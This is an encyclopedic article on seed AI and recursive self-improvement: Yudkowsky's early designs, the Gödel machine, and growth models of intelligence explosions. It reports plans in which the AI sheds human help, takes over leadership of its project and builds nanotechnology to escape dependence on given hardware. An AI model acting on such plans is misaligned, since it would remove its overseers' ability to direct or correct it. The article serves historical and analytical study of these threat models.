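# Seed AI: the idea of a self-improving artificial intelligence, and when it was expected to arrive

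## What is a seed AI?

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that starts out less intelligent than a person and makes itself more intelligent by rewriting its own program. Each improvement leaves it better at making the next one, and its designers hope that it will eventually surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, coined the term in the late 1990s. For some years around 2000, a small group of enthusiasts tried to work out how to build one, debating largely on internet mailing lists.

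The clearest short definition comes from Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: AI*, posted on 24 November 1999 to the Extropians list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Yudkowsky, calling himself "the person who invented the term", was replying to a member who had dismissed talk of seed AI becoming an enemy of humanity. He wrote that a seed AI understands its own source code, the instructions that make up a program, and can rewrite both that code and its architecture, the overall plan of how its parts fit together. It redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, until it either reaches the limits of the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology.

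### The conditions in the definition

Several conditions sit inside this definition, and a program could meet some of them without the others.

A seed AI begins below human level. Yudkowsky gave no starting level in the November post, but *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a strategy document that he revised through 2000, described the program as "initially dumber than human". This was much of the idea's appeal to a small team, which would have to write only the beginnings of a mind. How far below human level the program could start was an open question. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design study, considered both the assumption that self-improvement takes off only from near-human intelligence and the assumption that a self-modifying program with no general intelligence could start the build-up. Yudkowsky called the first assumption the cautious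 one for forecasting and the second the cautious one for safety.

A seed AI also has to understand itself. Any program can open a file and change characters in it, so access to its own code is not enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that reading the grammar of a programming language is much easier than understanding what a piece of code is for. The AI needs a working model of itself to predict what a change will do before making it. In this sense he was willing to say that a seed AI must be self-aware, but he set aside whether it has conscious experience.

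A seed AI can redesign itself rather than just tune itself, because it can change its own architecture. A program that speeds up one of its routines still has the same abilities as before. In *Human AI to superhuman*, an earlier post to the same list, Yudkowsky (1998) expected architecture to be the main bottleneck. He thought an AI would stall unless it understood its own architecture, which would let it design new abilities for itself.

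In "recursive self-improvement", each gain has to help produce the next. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates source code into fast machine code, doesn't do this. A programmer can run the compiler on itself and get a faster compiler, but the new one applies the same optimizations as the old one, so a second pass yields nothing more. A seed AI would have to get better at redesigning itself with each round, not just faster at it.

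Finally, human help shrinks as the program's ability grows. This condition is implicit in the 1999 definition and clearer in the later documents. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described the program's early self-improvement as "mostly blind", so the programmers supply nearly all the understanding at that stage, though by the end they supply none. He distinguished slow improvement that depends on human help from rapid, self-directed change. He did not claim to know how fast the shift would happen, but he thought an extremely fast rise in ability was the most likely outcome.

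### Molecular nanotechnology

Nanotechnology appears in the definition as a stopping point. These writers used the word to mean molecular nanotechnology, the proposed construction of objects atom by atom with tiny programmable machines. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analyzed possible designs in *Nanosystems* (1992). Yudkowsky took from *Nanosystems* the figure of a one-kilogram computer that performs 10²¹ operations a second, about ten thousand times his upper estimate for the human brain. He also called nanotechnology "rapid infrastructure", because an AI able to make such things would no longer depend on the hardware that people had given it.

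Drexler's designs also included manufacturing systems that could copy themselves in less than an hour. If the number of machines doubled every hour, one machine would become nearly 17 million in a day, as long as raw material and energy held out. Yudkowsky concluded that replicating machines could reduce the living world to dust within days. He thought such accidents were fairly easy to prevent and worried far more about weapons. These were all calculations about machines that nobody had made, but they gave nanotechnology two roles in the thinking about seed AI. It was a tool that a successful AI would use, and a danger that might arrive before the AI did.

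### The formula of 2002

Yudkowsky (2002) later wrote in *Re: AI: This is how we do it*, a four-line reply to a correspondent, that seed AI equals general AI plus self-improving AI plus Friendly AI. General AI here means a program that can think about any subject, as people can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. Friendly AI was his name for AI that acts to benefit people and avoids harming them, even once it can make its own plans in the world. He guessed that general intelligence would take 80 per cent of the effort, and self-improvement and Friendliness 10 per cent each.

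He didn't base these numbers on a calculation, but they show where he thought the difficulty lay. He attributed a tenth of the work to self-rewriting, the feature that gives seed AI its name, and most of the rest to general AI, which researchers had been failing to build since the 1950s. Anyone who doubted that general AI was near therefore had reason to doubt that seed AI was near, even if self-rewriting proved easy.

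Friendliness was a later addition to Yudkowsky's formula, which by 2002 excluded self-improving programs that were not Friendly. In the 1999 post, he wrote that he was certainly not worried about a seed AI turning on humanity. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his change of mind to between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superhuman intelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

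### Good and Vinge

The idea of machines designing better machines is older than the term "seed AI". The classic version of the argument appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He expected that first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work, since machines would be designing them.

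Good's argument starts from a machine that already exceeds human ability, and it does not explain how to build one. A seed AI would start improving itself while still below human level. This requires more, because a program that is worse than people at most things must still be good enough at programming to improve itself. Good also describes a succession of machines, while a seed AI is a single program that rewrites itself. This difference may not matter much, since little of the original code may survive after enough rounds of redesign, and it becomes hard to say in what sense the program is still the same one.

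The other ancestor is the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence, probably within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought it might happen in several ways: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might do so together with their users, people might merge so closely with their machines that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. Vinge suspected that strengthening human intelligence would be much easier than building an artificial one from nothing.

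Yudkowsky used the word with close to this meaning. In *The Plan to Singularity* he defined the Singularity as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, with seed AI as the best way to bring it about. Other writers came to use the word for almost any great acceleration in technology or economic growth, so Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, insisted on distinguishing an intelligence explosion from such acceleration. His example was the economist Robin Hanson's model of an economy run by software copies of human brains. Such an economy might double in size every few months, but the model contains no intelligence explosion because nothing in it is smarter than the smartest human.

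### What a seed AI is not

General AI is most easily mistaken for seed AI because a finished seed AI would be a general AI, but a general AI need not be able to improve itself. The philosopher Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement, made this point in 1998. He had no doubt that somebody would eventually build a human-level AI, but he doubted that it would lead straight to a drastically superior one. Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised and said that his first long design document grew out of his attempt to answer it. He replied that a seed AI that had reached human level would already be a far better programmer than it needed to be to improve further. This is a fair answer for an AI that reached human level by reprogramming itself, but a weaker one for an AI that people brought to human level by other means, so More's doubt still applies in that case.

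A program that merely learns is not a seed AI either. *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia-style entry on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, quotes the computer scientist Arthur Samuel, who in 1959 described machine learning as giving computers the ability to learn without explicit programming. An ordinary learning program gets better at its task, but its programmers chose the procedure it learns by, and that procedure does not change. An older version of the entry compared this to a person, who can learn mathematics but cannot rebuild their brain to learn faster.

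The line between a seed AI and an ordinary learning program is not always sharp. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, consisted almost entirely of heuristics, or rules of thumb, which could alter other heuristics, including the ones that did the altering. For example, the rule "investigate extreme cases" became "investigate cases close to extremes". In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky called Eurisko the best existing example of a seed AI. It could change its own methods, which most learning programs could not do, but it was nowhere near understanding its own design as a whole.

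Self-improvement also differs from running on faster hardware. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and wondered whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to a single human insight. Speed can make an existing mind more productive without giving it new kinds of thoughts. In his 1998 post, Yudkowsky described intelligence as the product of power, the raw computing capacity available, and efficiency, how well the program uses it. A new computer adds power from outside, whereas a self-improving AI raises its own efficiency by optimizing its code, and gets better at this as it becomes more intelligent. Yudkowsky still thought it almost certain that an AI would need some minimum of power before it could take off, and that with too little it might stay at the same level for years until better computers arrived.

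### Who worked on it

Yudkowsky was eighteen when he announced the design document that grew out of the dispute with More. He presented it as half finished and offered several alternative titles, including "The Art of Seed AIs" and "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps" (Yudkowsky 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI*). Many of his first readers and critics came from the Extropians list. In 1999 he started a separate list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity, and he named the Extropians list as its "original parent" (Yudkowsky 1999, *LIST: Singularitarians*).

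On 27 July 2000, Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Timelines Wiki, the nonprofit's stated purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had first wanted an open-source project and a whole industry around it, but now thought that a private research team might manage with fewer resources, in three stages of development. When the Institute obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, it announced in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it would design, develop and teach the seed AI "which becomes the first transhuman Artificial Intelligence", meaning one more intelligent than any human. According to the EA Forum, the organization has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, since 2013.

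Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, pursued a similar goal with far more staff. His company, which began in 1997 as Intelligenesis and later became Webmind Inc., had offices in New York and a large engineering group in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. It planned to complete a program that could learn and hold conversations, and only then give it the ability to rewrite its own source code. The company closed on 2 April 2001, before it got that far. A week later, Goertzel (2001) wrote about the bankruptcy in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, recalling that the first investment had been enough for only a few months. Part of the research team carried on and looked for new money. Goertzel knew Yudkowsky's work and praised *Creating Friendly AI* in a comment printed at the front of it, but Webmind and the Singularity Institute were separate efforts.

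### How the meaning drifted

Later writers kept the term but changed its meaning. The revision history of the LessWrong entry *Seed AI*, which Daniel Trenor began, shows several of these changes. The earliest wording described a seed AI as a starting point for self-improvement and required it to improve itself in a way that would produce Friendly AI. Later edits replaced this requirement with stability, meaning that the program must preserve its original goals through every modification. The two requirements differ because a program with a harmful goal could preserve it perfectly, which would meet the second requirement but not the first.

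Another edit added that a seed AI rewrites itself "without human intervention". The editors excluded IBM's question-answering system Watson and the knowledge base Cyc because people made the improvements to their code. Yudkowsky's own plan would have trouble meeting this requirement in its early years, when programmers were to do most of the work and teach the program as it grew. A program that improves itself with a good deal of human help may be a young seed AI under the 1999 definition, but not under the later wording. LessWrong editors have since marked the entry as needing an update because it still describes the Singularity Institute as trying to build a seed AI.

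## How was a seed AI meant to be built and to improve itself?

Under Yudkowsky's first full plan for a seed AI, people would do most of the work for years. They would write a new programming language and then a series of AI programs, each with a better grasp of its own code than the one before. Only the last program would count as a seed AI. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had worked out this sequence backwards, starting from a design for the final program that he had published in 1998. On 28 April 1999, he saw what he took to be a direct path to that program from programming tools he had been sketching.

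He believed a mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget to build. The core software would therefore be open source, free for anyone to use and change, and would first be used to make ordinary business programming cheaper. If it did that well, companies would adopt it for their own reasons, and a whole industry would improve the parts that a research team could later use to build a seed AI.

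### Flare

The programming language was called Flare. In most languages a program is a piece of text, and much of its meaning exists only in the programmer's head. A Flare program would instead be a tree of labelled items in XML, a standard format for structured data. A programmer could attach a note to any item, for example that a routine must never change anything outside itself, and another program could read the note.

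The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) compared this with LISP, an older language whose programs also have the same form as their data. In LISP an item's meaning often depends on its position in a list, so inserting a new item can change the meaning of its neighbours. In Flare the meaning would depend on the item's name, so a program could add to its own code with less risk of breaking it.

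An early AI could use this to experiment on itself. The programmers would mark a routine with the rules it had to obey and a set of tests. The AI would alter the routine, run it, discard any version that broke a rule, and compare the rest on the tests. People would still decide what counted as correct and what counted as better. The Institute expected Flare to solve problems that no other language realistically could. But it thought Flare would play only a small part in creating AI, and attributed 90 per cent of self-improving AI, perhaps even 97 per cent, to cognitive science. Flare would mainly save researchers from having to become experts on compilers before they could start.

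Yudkowsky planned three versions of the Flare language. Flare Zero would leave out the harder features, so that he could hand the job to another programmer. Flare One would let a program examine its own running state. Flare Two would build AI into the language, so that the computer could detect when a programmer made a silly mistake.

### Aicore

The AI programs belonged to a line called Aicore. Each would have a general framework plus "domdules", or domain modules, that gave it competence in particular subjects. A finished domdule for source code would let the AI represent a program in data structures that mirrored its parts, notice simple facts about it, such as that two routines do the same work, understand what the parts were for, and invent new code to meet a goal. Yudkowsky compared this domdule to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles sight. People have no equivalent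 for code, so he likened a human programmer to a blind painter filling in a picture one pixel at a time.

The first version, Aicore One, also called "Chrystalyn", would fall well short of this. Programmers would write its noticing functions by hand, with fixed meanings, and connect its modules to one another. It could revise its own heuristics at least as freely as Eurisko had, but it could not change its architecture or learn a new subject by itself.

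With Aicore Two, copies of the program around the world would share their discoveries through a "Planetary AI Pool". A word processor that had learned to offer the date whenever its user began a new diary entry could share that behavior with other word processors. Yudkowsky expected that the pool on its own would apply far more computing power to small adjustments without producing anything more intelligent than the best single copy, and he worried that the copies might find all the easy gains in the first two days.

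### The self-optimizing compiler

After a few years of such work, the AI would know enough about code to translate any programming language into Flare, and Flare into fast machine code, the instructions a processor carries out. It could also turn machine code back into readable source code with comments. It could then understand and optimize every part of its own program. Yudkowsky credited this idea of a "self-optimizing compiler" to Dan Clemmensen, another Singularity enthusiast. By this stage, people would have supplied a large library of modules for understanding code, and the AI would do the translating and optimizing.

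Reading and rewriting all of its own code would not be enough to make such a program a seed AI, as a small example shows.

Suppose a programmer writes an optimizing compiler in the language it compiles and uses a crude translator to produce a first working copy, A. A takes 100 seconds to compile a certain large program. The programmer runs A on the compiler's source code and gets a second copy, B, which produces the same output as A in 50 seconds. The programmer then runs B on the same source code. Because B follows the same rules as A, the third copy is identical to B, and further passes would not make the compiler any faster.

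In *Recursion, Magic*, Yudkowsky (2008) allowed one exception, for a compiler that normally runs out of time before trying every optimization. Running faster would let it try more of them, so a second pass would help a little. In his illustration, a first gain of 20 per cent rises to a total of 24 per cent and then 24.8 per cent, but never exceeds 25 per cent.

Now suppose the compiler processes one routine at a time, and somebody realizes it could analyze the whole program and delete every unused routine. The source code doesn't contain this idea, and running the old compiler faster won't add it. Once somebody writes it in, the compiler can remove code that it couldn't before, including some of its own. It improves the next time it compiles itself and then stops until somebody has another idea, whereas a seed AI would have to come up with the ideas itself.

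### Aicore Three and the missing spark

Aicore Three would take the program closer to this. Its modules would learn how to connect to each other, though people might still have to label their parts. The programmers would document the code in a form the AI could understand, and the AI might replace much of that code with its own.

Yudkowsky called all this "necessary, but not sufficient". He expected a superbly optimized program with a few new tricks, but "not a wholly new design with an interesting new purpose". It might be very good at manipulating code and still be unable to do scientific research or hold a philosophical conversation. He expected it to lack a "spark of creativity, of smartness", by which he seems to have meant the ability to think of a design that nobody had given it. He wasn't certain of this, and in case the spark appeared early, he wanted Aicore Three's goal system to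 have nearly all the safety precautions he would want in a real AI.

### Elisson and the final run

The Elisson project, named after the seed AI in the 1998 design, was meant to add the spark. A research team would take the best available Aicore and explain every level of its design to it, from the low-level code to the architecture and the reasons for choosing it. They would also give it the goal of "better thinking", which Yudkowsky defined as better representing, predicting and manipulating reality. Elisson could then judge any proposed design for a mind by how well it served that goal, and would begin to propose its own.

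He argued only briefly that this would work. In theory, he wrote, a massive search of all possible designs could find any innovation, so a self-modifying mind that understands searching should be able to innovate in practice. This is the weakest step in the plan. There are far too many possible designs to search them all, and a partial search succeeds only if the program knows where to look. Knowing where to look is much of what people mean by creativity, so the argument comes close to assuming what Elisson was supposed to add.

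The last step would begin when Elisson rewrote itself, showed flashes of real intelligence, and then reached the limits of the computers at hand. The Institute would quietly rent the best available supercomputer, perhaps paying a couple of million dollars for a few days. Yudkowsky had earlier wanted to spread the final program across the internet, but dropped the idea mainly because it might provoke public protest or regulation. If that machine proved too small, the team would go back to research and wait for a larger supercomputer.

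If the run succeeded, the AI would take over leadership of the project. People would give it a basement laboratory with a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. Yudkowsky expected the AI to use these to develop molecular nanotechnology within hours or weeks, but he added that he was no expert on nanotechnology and might be completely wrong.

### The smaller plan

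After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky replaced this long series of technologies with a private project in three stages. He had previously thought a mind too complex for any one project, and he attributed the change largely to a better understanding of the problem. Two months before the founding, he had released a new design document and announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky (2000), in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*). The new plan rested on a theory, without a working program to support it. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case seed AI turned out to be harder than he now hoped.

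*Milestones for GISAI*, a mailing-list post of August 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001), describes the three stages. In the first, programmers would try to build a general intelligence while the program modified itself without understanding, much as Eurisko had. The earliest milestones were to get the parts working separately, and then together to produce one "choreographed" thought, which the programmers had planned in advance. Later the team would hand-code a concept such as "three billiard balls", delete it, and place the AI in a simulated world where the concept was useful, to see whether the AI formed it again unaided. Yudkowsky guessed that the program might learn noughts and crosses at around this point.

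In the second stage, the AI would apply its general intelligence to its own design and replace its Flare code with machine code of its own, a step Yudkowsky called "the drop into machine code". Its programmers had to complete the structure of its Friendliness before then. In the third stage, the programmers' work would be more like teaching than programming. They would bring the AI's design skills up to human level, or buy it more hardware, until it could continue without them.

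In the 1999 plan, the AI was to master machine code while it was still a programming tool, and reach general intelligence last. By 2001 the order had changed, and the AI needed general intelligence before it could rewrite itself in machine code.

### *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a long chapter for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing, gives the fullest account of the later design. Most of it describes a general intelligence as a system with five levels: code, sensory modalities (the equivalents of sight or hearing), concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Part III discusses what such a system could do once it had been built. Yudkowsky warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI", because a program needs some intelligence before it can improve itself. He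 also called AI tools "highly overrated" as a step towards more complex AI, although his first plan had started with them.

He then listed the advantages that an artificial mind might have over a brain. Several concern the mind's access to its own workings. A person can think about thoughts but cannot observe or adjust individual neurons, whereas a program could inspect itself down to the lowest level. It could also have a sense for code, the old idea of the "codic cortex", which might let it program better than humans while its general intelligence was still below theirs.

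Other advantages come from the hardware. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip of 2002 could carry out billions of sequential steps in that time. A program can also move to a larger computer. Yudkowsky noted that the capacity of the human prefrontal cortex grew sixfold compared with that of other primates over about five million years of evolution. Computing power would grow sixfold in 3.9 years if it doubled every 18 months. Artificial minds might also exchange skills and memories directly, or pool all their hardware in one large mind. To illustrate the advantage of a larger mind over several smaller ones, he remarked that one person has a much greater advantage over six chimpanzees than six people have over one person.

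Finally, a program's designers can plan two changes together that help in combination but would each do harm alone. Evolution will almost never produce such a pair.

Yudkowsky also listed the brain's advantages. By his estimate it had far more raw computing power than any supercomputer of the time, its cells had built-in support for recognizing patterns, and it had a long record of actually working. He cautioned that the strengths of ordinary programs might not carry over to a real AI. This caution matters more for a sense for code than for speed and extra memory. Computers have speed and memory without any theory of the mind, although a program still has to be able to use them. To give an AI a sense for code, somebody would first have to work out how to build a sense, and then build one for something that no animal has ever perceived.

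Self-improvement was the last item on Yudkowsky's list, and he distinguished a weak form from a strong one. Human culture improves itself weakly, because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge but their brains have stayed roughly the same. A seed AI would improve itself strongly, because its discoveries would change the mind that made them. At first, though, the programmers would do nearly all the improving, so he didn't conclude that progress would be fast right away.

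He described how an AI's understanding of code might grow:

- At first it can change code only in ways that leave the underlying method alone, as an optimizing compiler does.
- Later it recognizes that two differently written pieces of code serve the same purpose.
- Later still it can invent new methods and test whether they make its thinking more useful.
- Eventually it has a concept of intelligence that it can trace all the way down to its own source code, and it can add a new kind of mental process to itself.

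This is a more precise version of the "spark of creativity". Yudkowsky added that being able to invent something does not make the invention good, and that an AI at the top of this scale might still produce worse ideas than its programmers. His separate scale for the division of labour began with an AI that was no more help than a compiler and ended with one that made the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. He left out later stages because he considered the subject taboo among AI researchers.

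### The Gödel machine

Yudkowsky's seed AI would rely on its own fallible judgement about which changes were improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, proposed a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was worth making. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), he named the design after the logician Kurt Gödel, who had shown in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves.

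The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world in any ordinary way, and the other searches for proofs. Its designers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what they know about the environment, and the machine's goal. The goal takes the form of a utility function, u, such as the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life at time T:

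u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of its environment, r is the reward at each moment, and E stands for the expected value. The proof searcher writes candidate replacements for the machine's software, and for each one it looks for a proof of this statement:

u[ s(t₁) with switch = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switch = 0, Env(t₁) ]

Setting the switch to 1 makes the machine run the candidate at time t₁; otherwise it keeps running its present software. If the searcher finds a proof in time, the machine makes the change, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

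Keeping the present software also means continuing the search, so a proof has to show that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher might find later. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal", but he means relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and original searcher, so the new program is not necessarily the best one possible.

Such proofs are hard to find. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, so the machine will miss some real improvements. A related result, Rice's theorem, rules out any general method for deciding what an arbitrary program will compute. Schmidhuber replied that this matters little to a machine that will face only a limited number of events in a limited life. That is a reasonable answer to Rice's theorem, but it doesn't address how long the search for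 a proof would take.

His searcher divides its time among possible proof-writing programs according to a starting probability, which in his example falls with each additional instruction. If the language has 50 instructions and the shortest program that finds a useful proof is 20 instructions long, that program would get about one part in 10³⁴ of the searcher's time. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take roughly 300 million years to run each step of the program. Better starting probabilities would shorten the search. The machine can also shorten it by reusing proof methods that have worked before, but only after its first success.

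The improvements that are easy to prove useful also tend to be the wrong kind. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a routine in the proof searcher, which is clearly worth a moment's work whatever the exact rewards. The compiler in the earlier example made the same kind of improvement. To adopt a new way of forming concepts, the machine would need to prove how the change would affect its rewards for the rest of its life, in a world that its axioms describe only roughly.

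Schmidhuber argued that where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either", but programmers improve software every day without proofs, by trying changes and measuring the results. Some self-modifying systems of 2025 and 2026 also work this way, so a change that passes their tests may still be a mistake.

### What became of the designs

Flare got further than the AI programs it was meant to serve. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (24 July 2001) reported that the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin would lead the work. The Singularity Institute was still designing the language and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. The project's home page is still up and lists a team of five and describes the "current proposed design".

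Aicore One was "simply an idea" when Yudkowsky described it, and he expected to need at least a month of thought to turn it into a design. At the end of the 2002 chapter, he wrote that he intended to try building a mind as soon as the Institute found the money. He later stopped considering the theory useful for building an AI from scratch, although he still thought it a decent hypothesis about the evolution of human intelligence. He also declared everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete.

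## Would self-improvement speed up or run down?

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky predicted that a seed AI would go quickly from considerably dumber than a person to considerably smarter, with very little chance of stopping in between. If it did stop there, he thought the Singularity Institute would probably have to tell the public that a human-level AI existed and hope for the best.

Yudkowsky's main reason was that a seed AI's ability would feed back into its own design. Evolution made human brains, but smarter brains did not make evolution better at designing them. He therefore saw "no particular reason for the curves to have plateaus in the same places". He added that modern humans are better programmers than Neanderthals, so programming ability probably jumps around human level.

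The remark about Neanderthals doesn't help much, because Neanderthals had no computers to program. The argument about plateaus is better, but a self-improving program might still get stuck at some other point, including well below human level.

In his 1998 answer to Max More, Yudkowsky took this possibility seriously. He wrote that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that every kind of mind meets a bottleneck at that level. He guessed that an AI would meet a bottleneck below human level, and that a "sharp snap upwards" would then carry the AI past it.

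Much depended on how efficiently the first programmers used their hardware, and a less efficient design would lead to a faster intelligence explosion. If they needed a hundred times the brain's computing power to run a crude AI, and the AI later became as efficient as a brain, its original intelligence would need only 1 per cent of the machine and it could use the rest to grow. With more efficient programmers, the AI might reach human level on a tenth of the brain's power and have no spare hardware. Yudkowsky thought it could then stall, though for no more than ten years.

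Robin Hanson replied within a day that people had been making themselves more capable for a hundred thousand years, and that this experience pointed to slower growth. Smarter creatures find any given improvement easier, he argued, but they make the easy ones first. The whole economy improves together, and most growth comes from many small gains because big easy ones are rare. Yudkowsky answered that in Hanson's examples one thing improves another, whereas a seed AI improves itself. Each gain would either free enough capacity to make the next one or not, so he expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow progress only where people helped or added hardware.

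### What one improvement yields

A simple series makes this all-or-nothing claim easier to examine. Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of ability. The program puts that unit to work on itself and gains r more units, then puts those to work and gains r² more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 2. With r = 0.9 it never exceeds 10. For the self-compiling compiler described earlier, r is 0.2, so its total gain could never pass 25 per cent.

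At r = 1 there is no ceiling. Each round adds one unit, so the program gains 100 units in 100 rounds and can keep improving indefinitely, but only at a steady pace. When r is above 1, each round adds more than the last. With r = 1.1, the hundredth round alone adds about 12,500 units.

A process with r = 0.9 would be hard to recognize as running down while it was under way, because it takes 22 rounds to cover nine-tenths of the distance to its ceiling. The value of r also need not stay constant. Hanson's point about easy improvements implies that r falls as the program uses them up, so a process could begin with r above 1 and still run down.

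Early attempts supported the pessimists. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, described half a century of consistent failure to build a program that could learn and improve itself indefinitely, and noted that people had come to call the idea the "bootstrap fallacy". Those failures show that r was too low in the programs people had tried, but they are weak evidence about more capable programs. By 2026, AI systems were writing some of the code for their successors.

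In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to show how sharp the threshold at 1 can be. On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. While each neutron led on average to fewer than one new neutron, the radiation rose after every pull and then levelled off. When the average reached 1.0006, the radiation kept climbing, doubling every two minutes.

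It climbed that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The return on each neutron is the same in both cases, and only the time between generations differs. Yudkowsky said that uranium atoms are not intelligent and that he was not arguing by analogy. But the example shows that the series leaves out how long each round takes.

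### Growth over time

To include time, writers on the subject often use a differential equation:

dI/dt = kIᵖ

Here I is the system's intelligence, t is time, and k sets the initial pace. The exponent p measures how strongly the system's current intelligence affects the speed of further improvement. If p is 1, doubling the intelligence doubles the speed. If p is below 1, the speed less than doubles, and if p is above 1, it more than doubles.

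Starting from I = 1, the solution for any p other than 1 is:

I(t) = [1 + (1 − p)kt]^(1/(1 − p))

When p = 1, the solution is the ordinary exponential, eᵏᵗ. When p is above 1, the quantity in the square brackets falls to zero and I becomes infinite at time 1/(k(p − 1)). The table shows three cases that all start by improving at 50 per cent a year.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
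| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 3 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 4 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 years | 12.3 | 148 | – |

"Diminishing returns" can therefore mean two different things. Returns below 1 stop improvement in the series, but a p below 1 in this equation only lowers the percentage rate of growth, and the system still improves without limit.

Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats it as a sign that the equation must stop matching reality before that point. He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. For example, I grows as an exponential of an exponential if its rate of improvement is I × log I.

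### Two years, one year, six months

The most widely quoted argument for an explosion came from *Staring into the Singularity*, an early web essay by Yudkowsky. Computers double in speed every two years because researchers find ways to make them faster. Suppose that computers as able as people take over the research. Their first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, and the doubling after that takes six months:

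2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the computers would be infinitely fast. The waiting times form the earlier series with a ratio of one half. Because the terms are now times rather than gains, a ratio below 1 produces an explosion instead of a halt. The model corresponds to p = 2 in the differential equation. Ord credits it to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985.

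The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research and that further doublings are always possible. It also assumes that the AIs are as good at research as the people they replace, and that thinking speed alone sets the pace, with factories and laboratories always keeping up.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list, called this the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth, but objected that many more people worked on computer hardware than half a century earlier, yet the doubling time had not shortened in proportion. He also did not think that doubling their number the next year would double the rate of progress. Damien Sullivan, another member, added that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so he thought the researchers behind the historical rate were hardly "unenhanced minds".

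Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had meant the passage as an illustration, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified an endless series of doublings, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. He still thought it a minimum case, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in the quality of thought. Hanson answered that it might be far too optimistic to serve as a minimum. Hanson was right, because a model that leaves out factors that would speed up progress is a lower bound only if it doesn't also leave out factors that would slow it down.

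Hanson also asked for a proper analysis of timing. Yudkowsky refused to write growth equations, saying they would put his rough models in "impressive mathematical uniforms they are not entitled to wear". He later wrote on his website that the kind of Singularity he worked on had "little to do with Moore's Law", the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The first assumption is easy to relax. Suppose that each doubling of speed takes m times as much research as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast, so each waiting time is m/2 times the last:

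- If m = 1.5, the waits are 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, and they add up to 8 years. The explosion still happens, but later.
- If m = 2, every doubling takes 2 years, and growth is exponential.
- If m = 3, the waits are 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and so on, and progress slows down.

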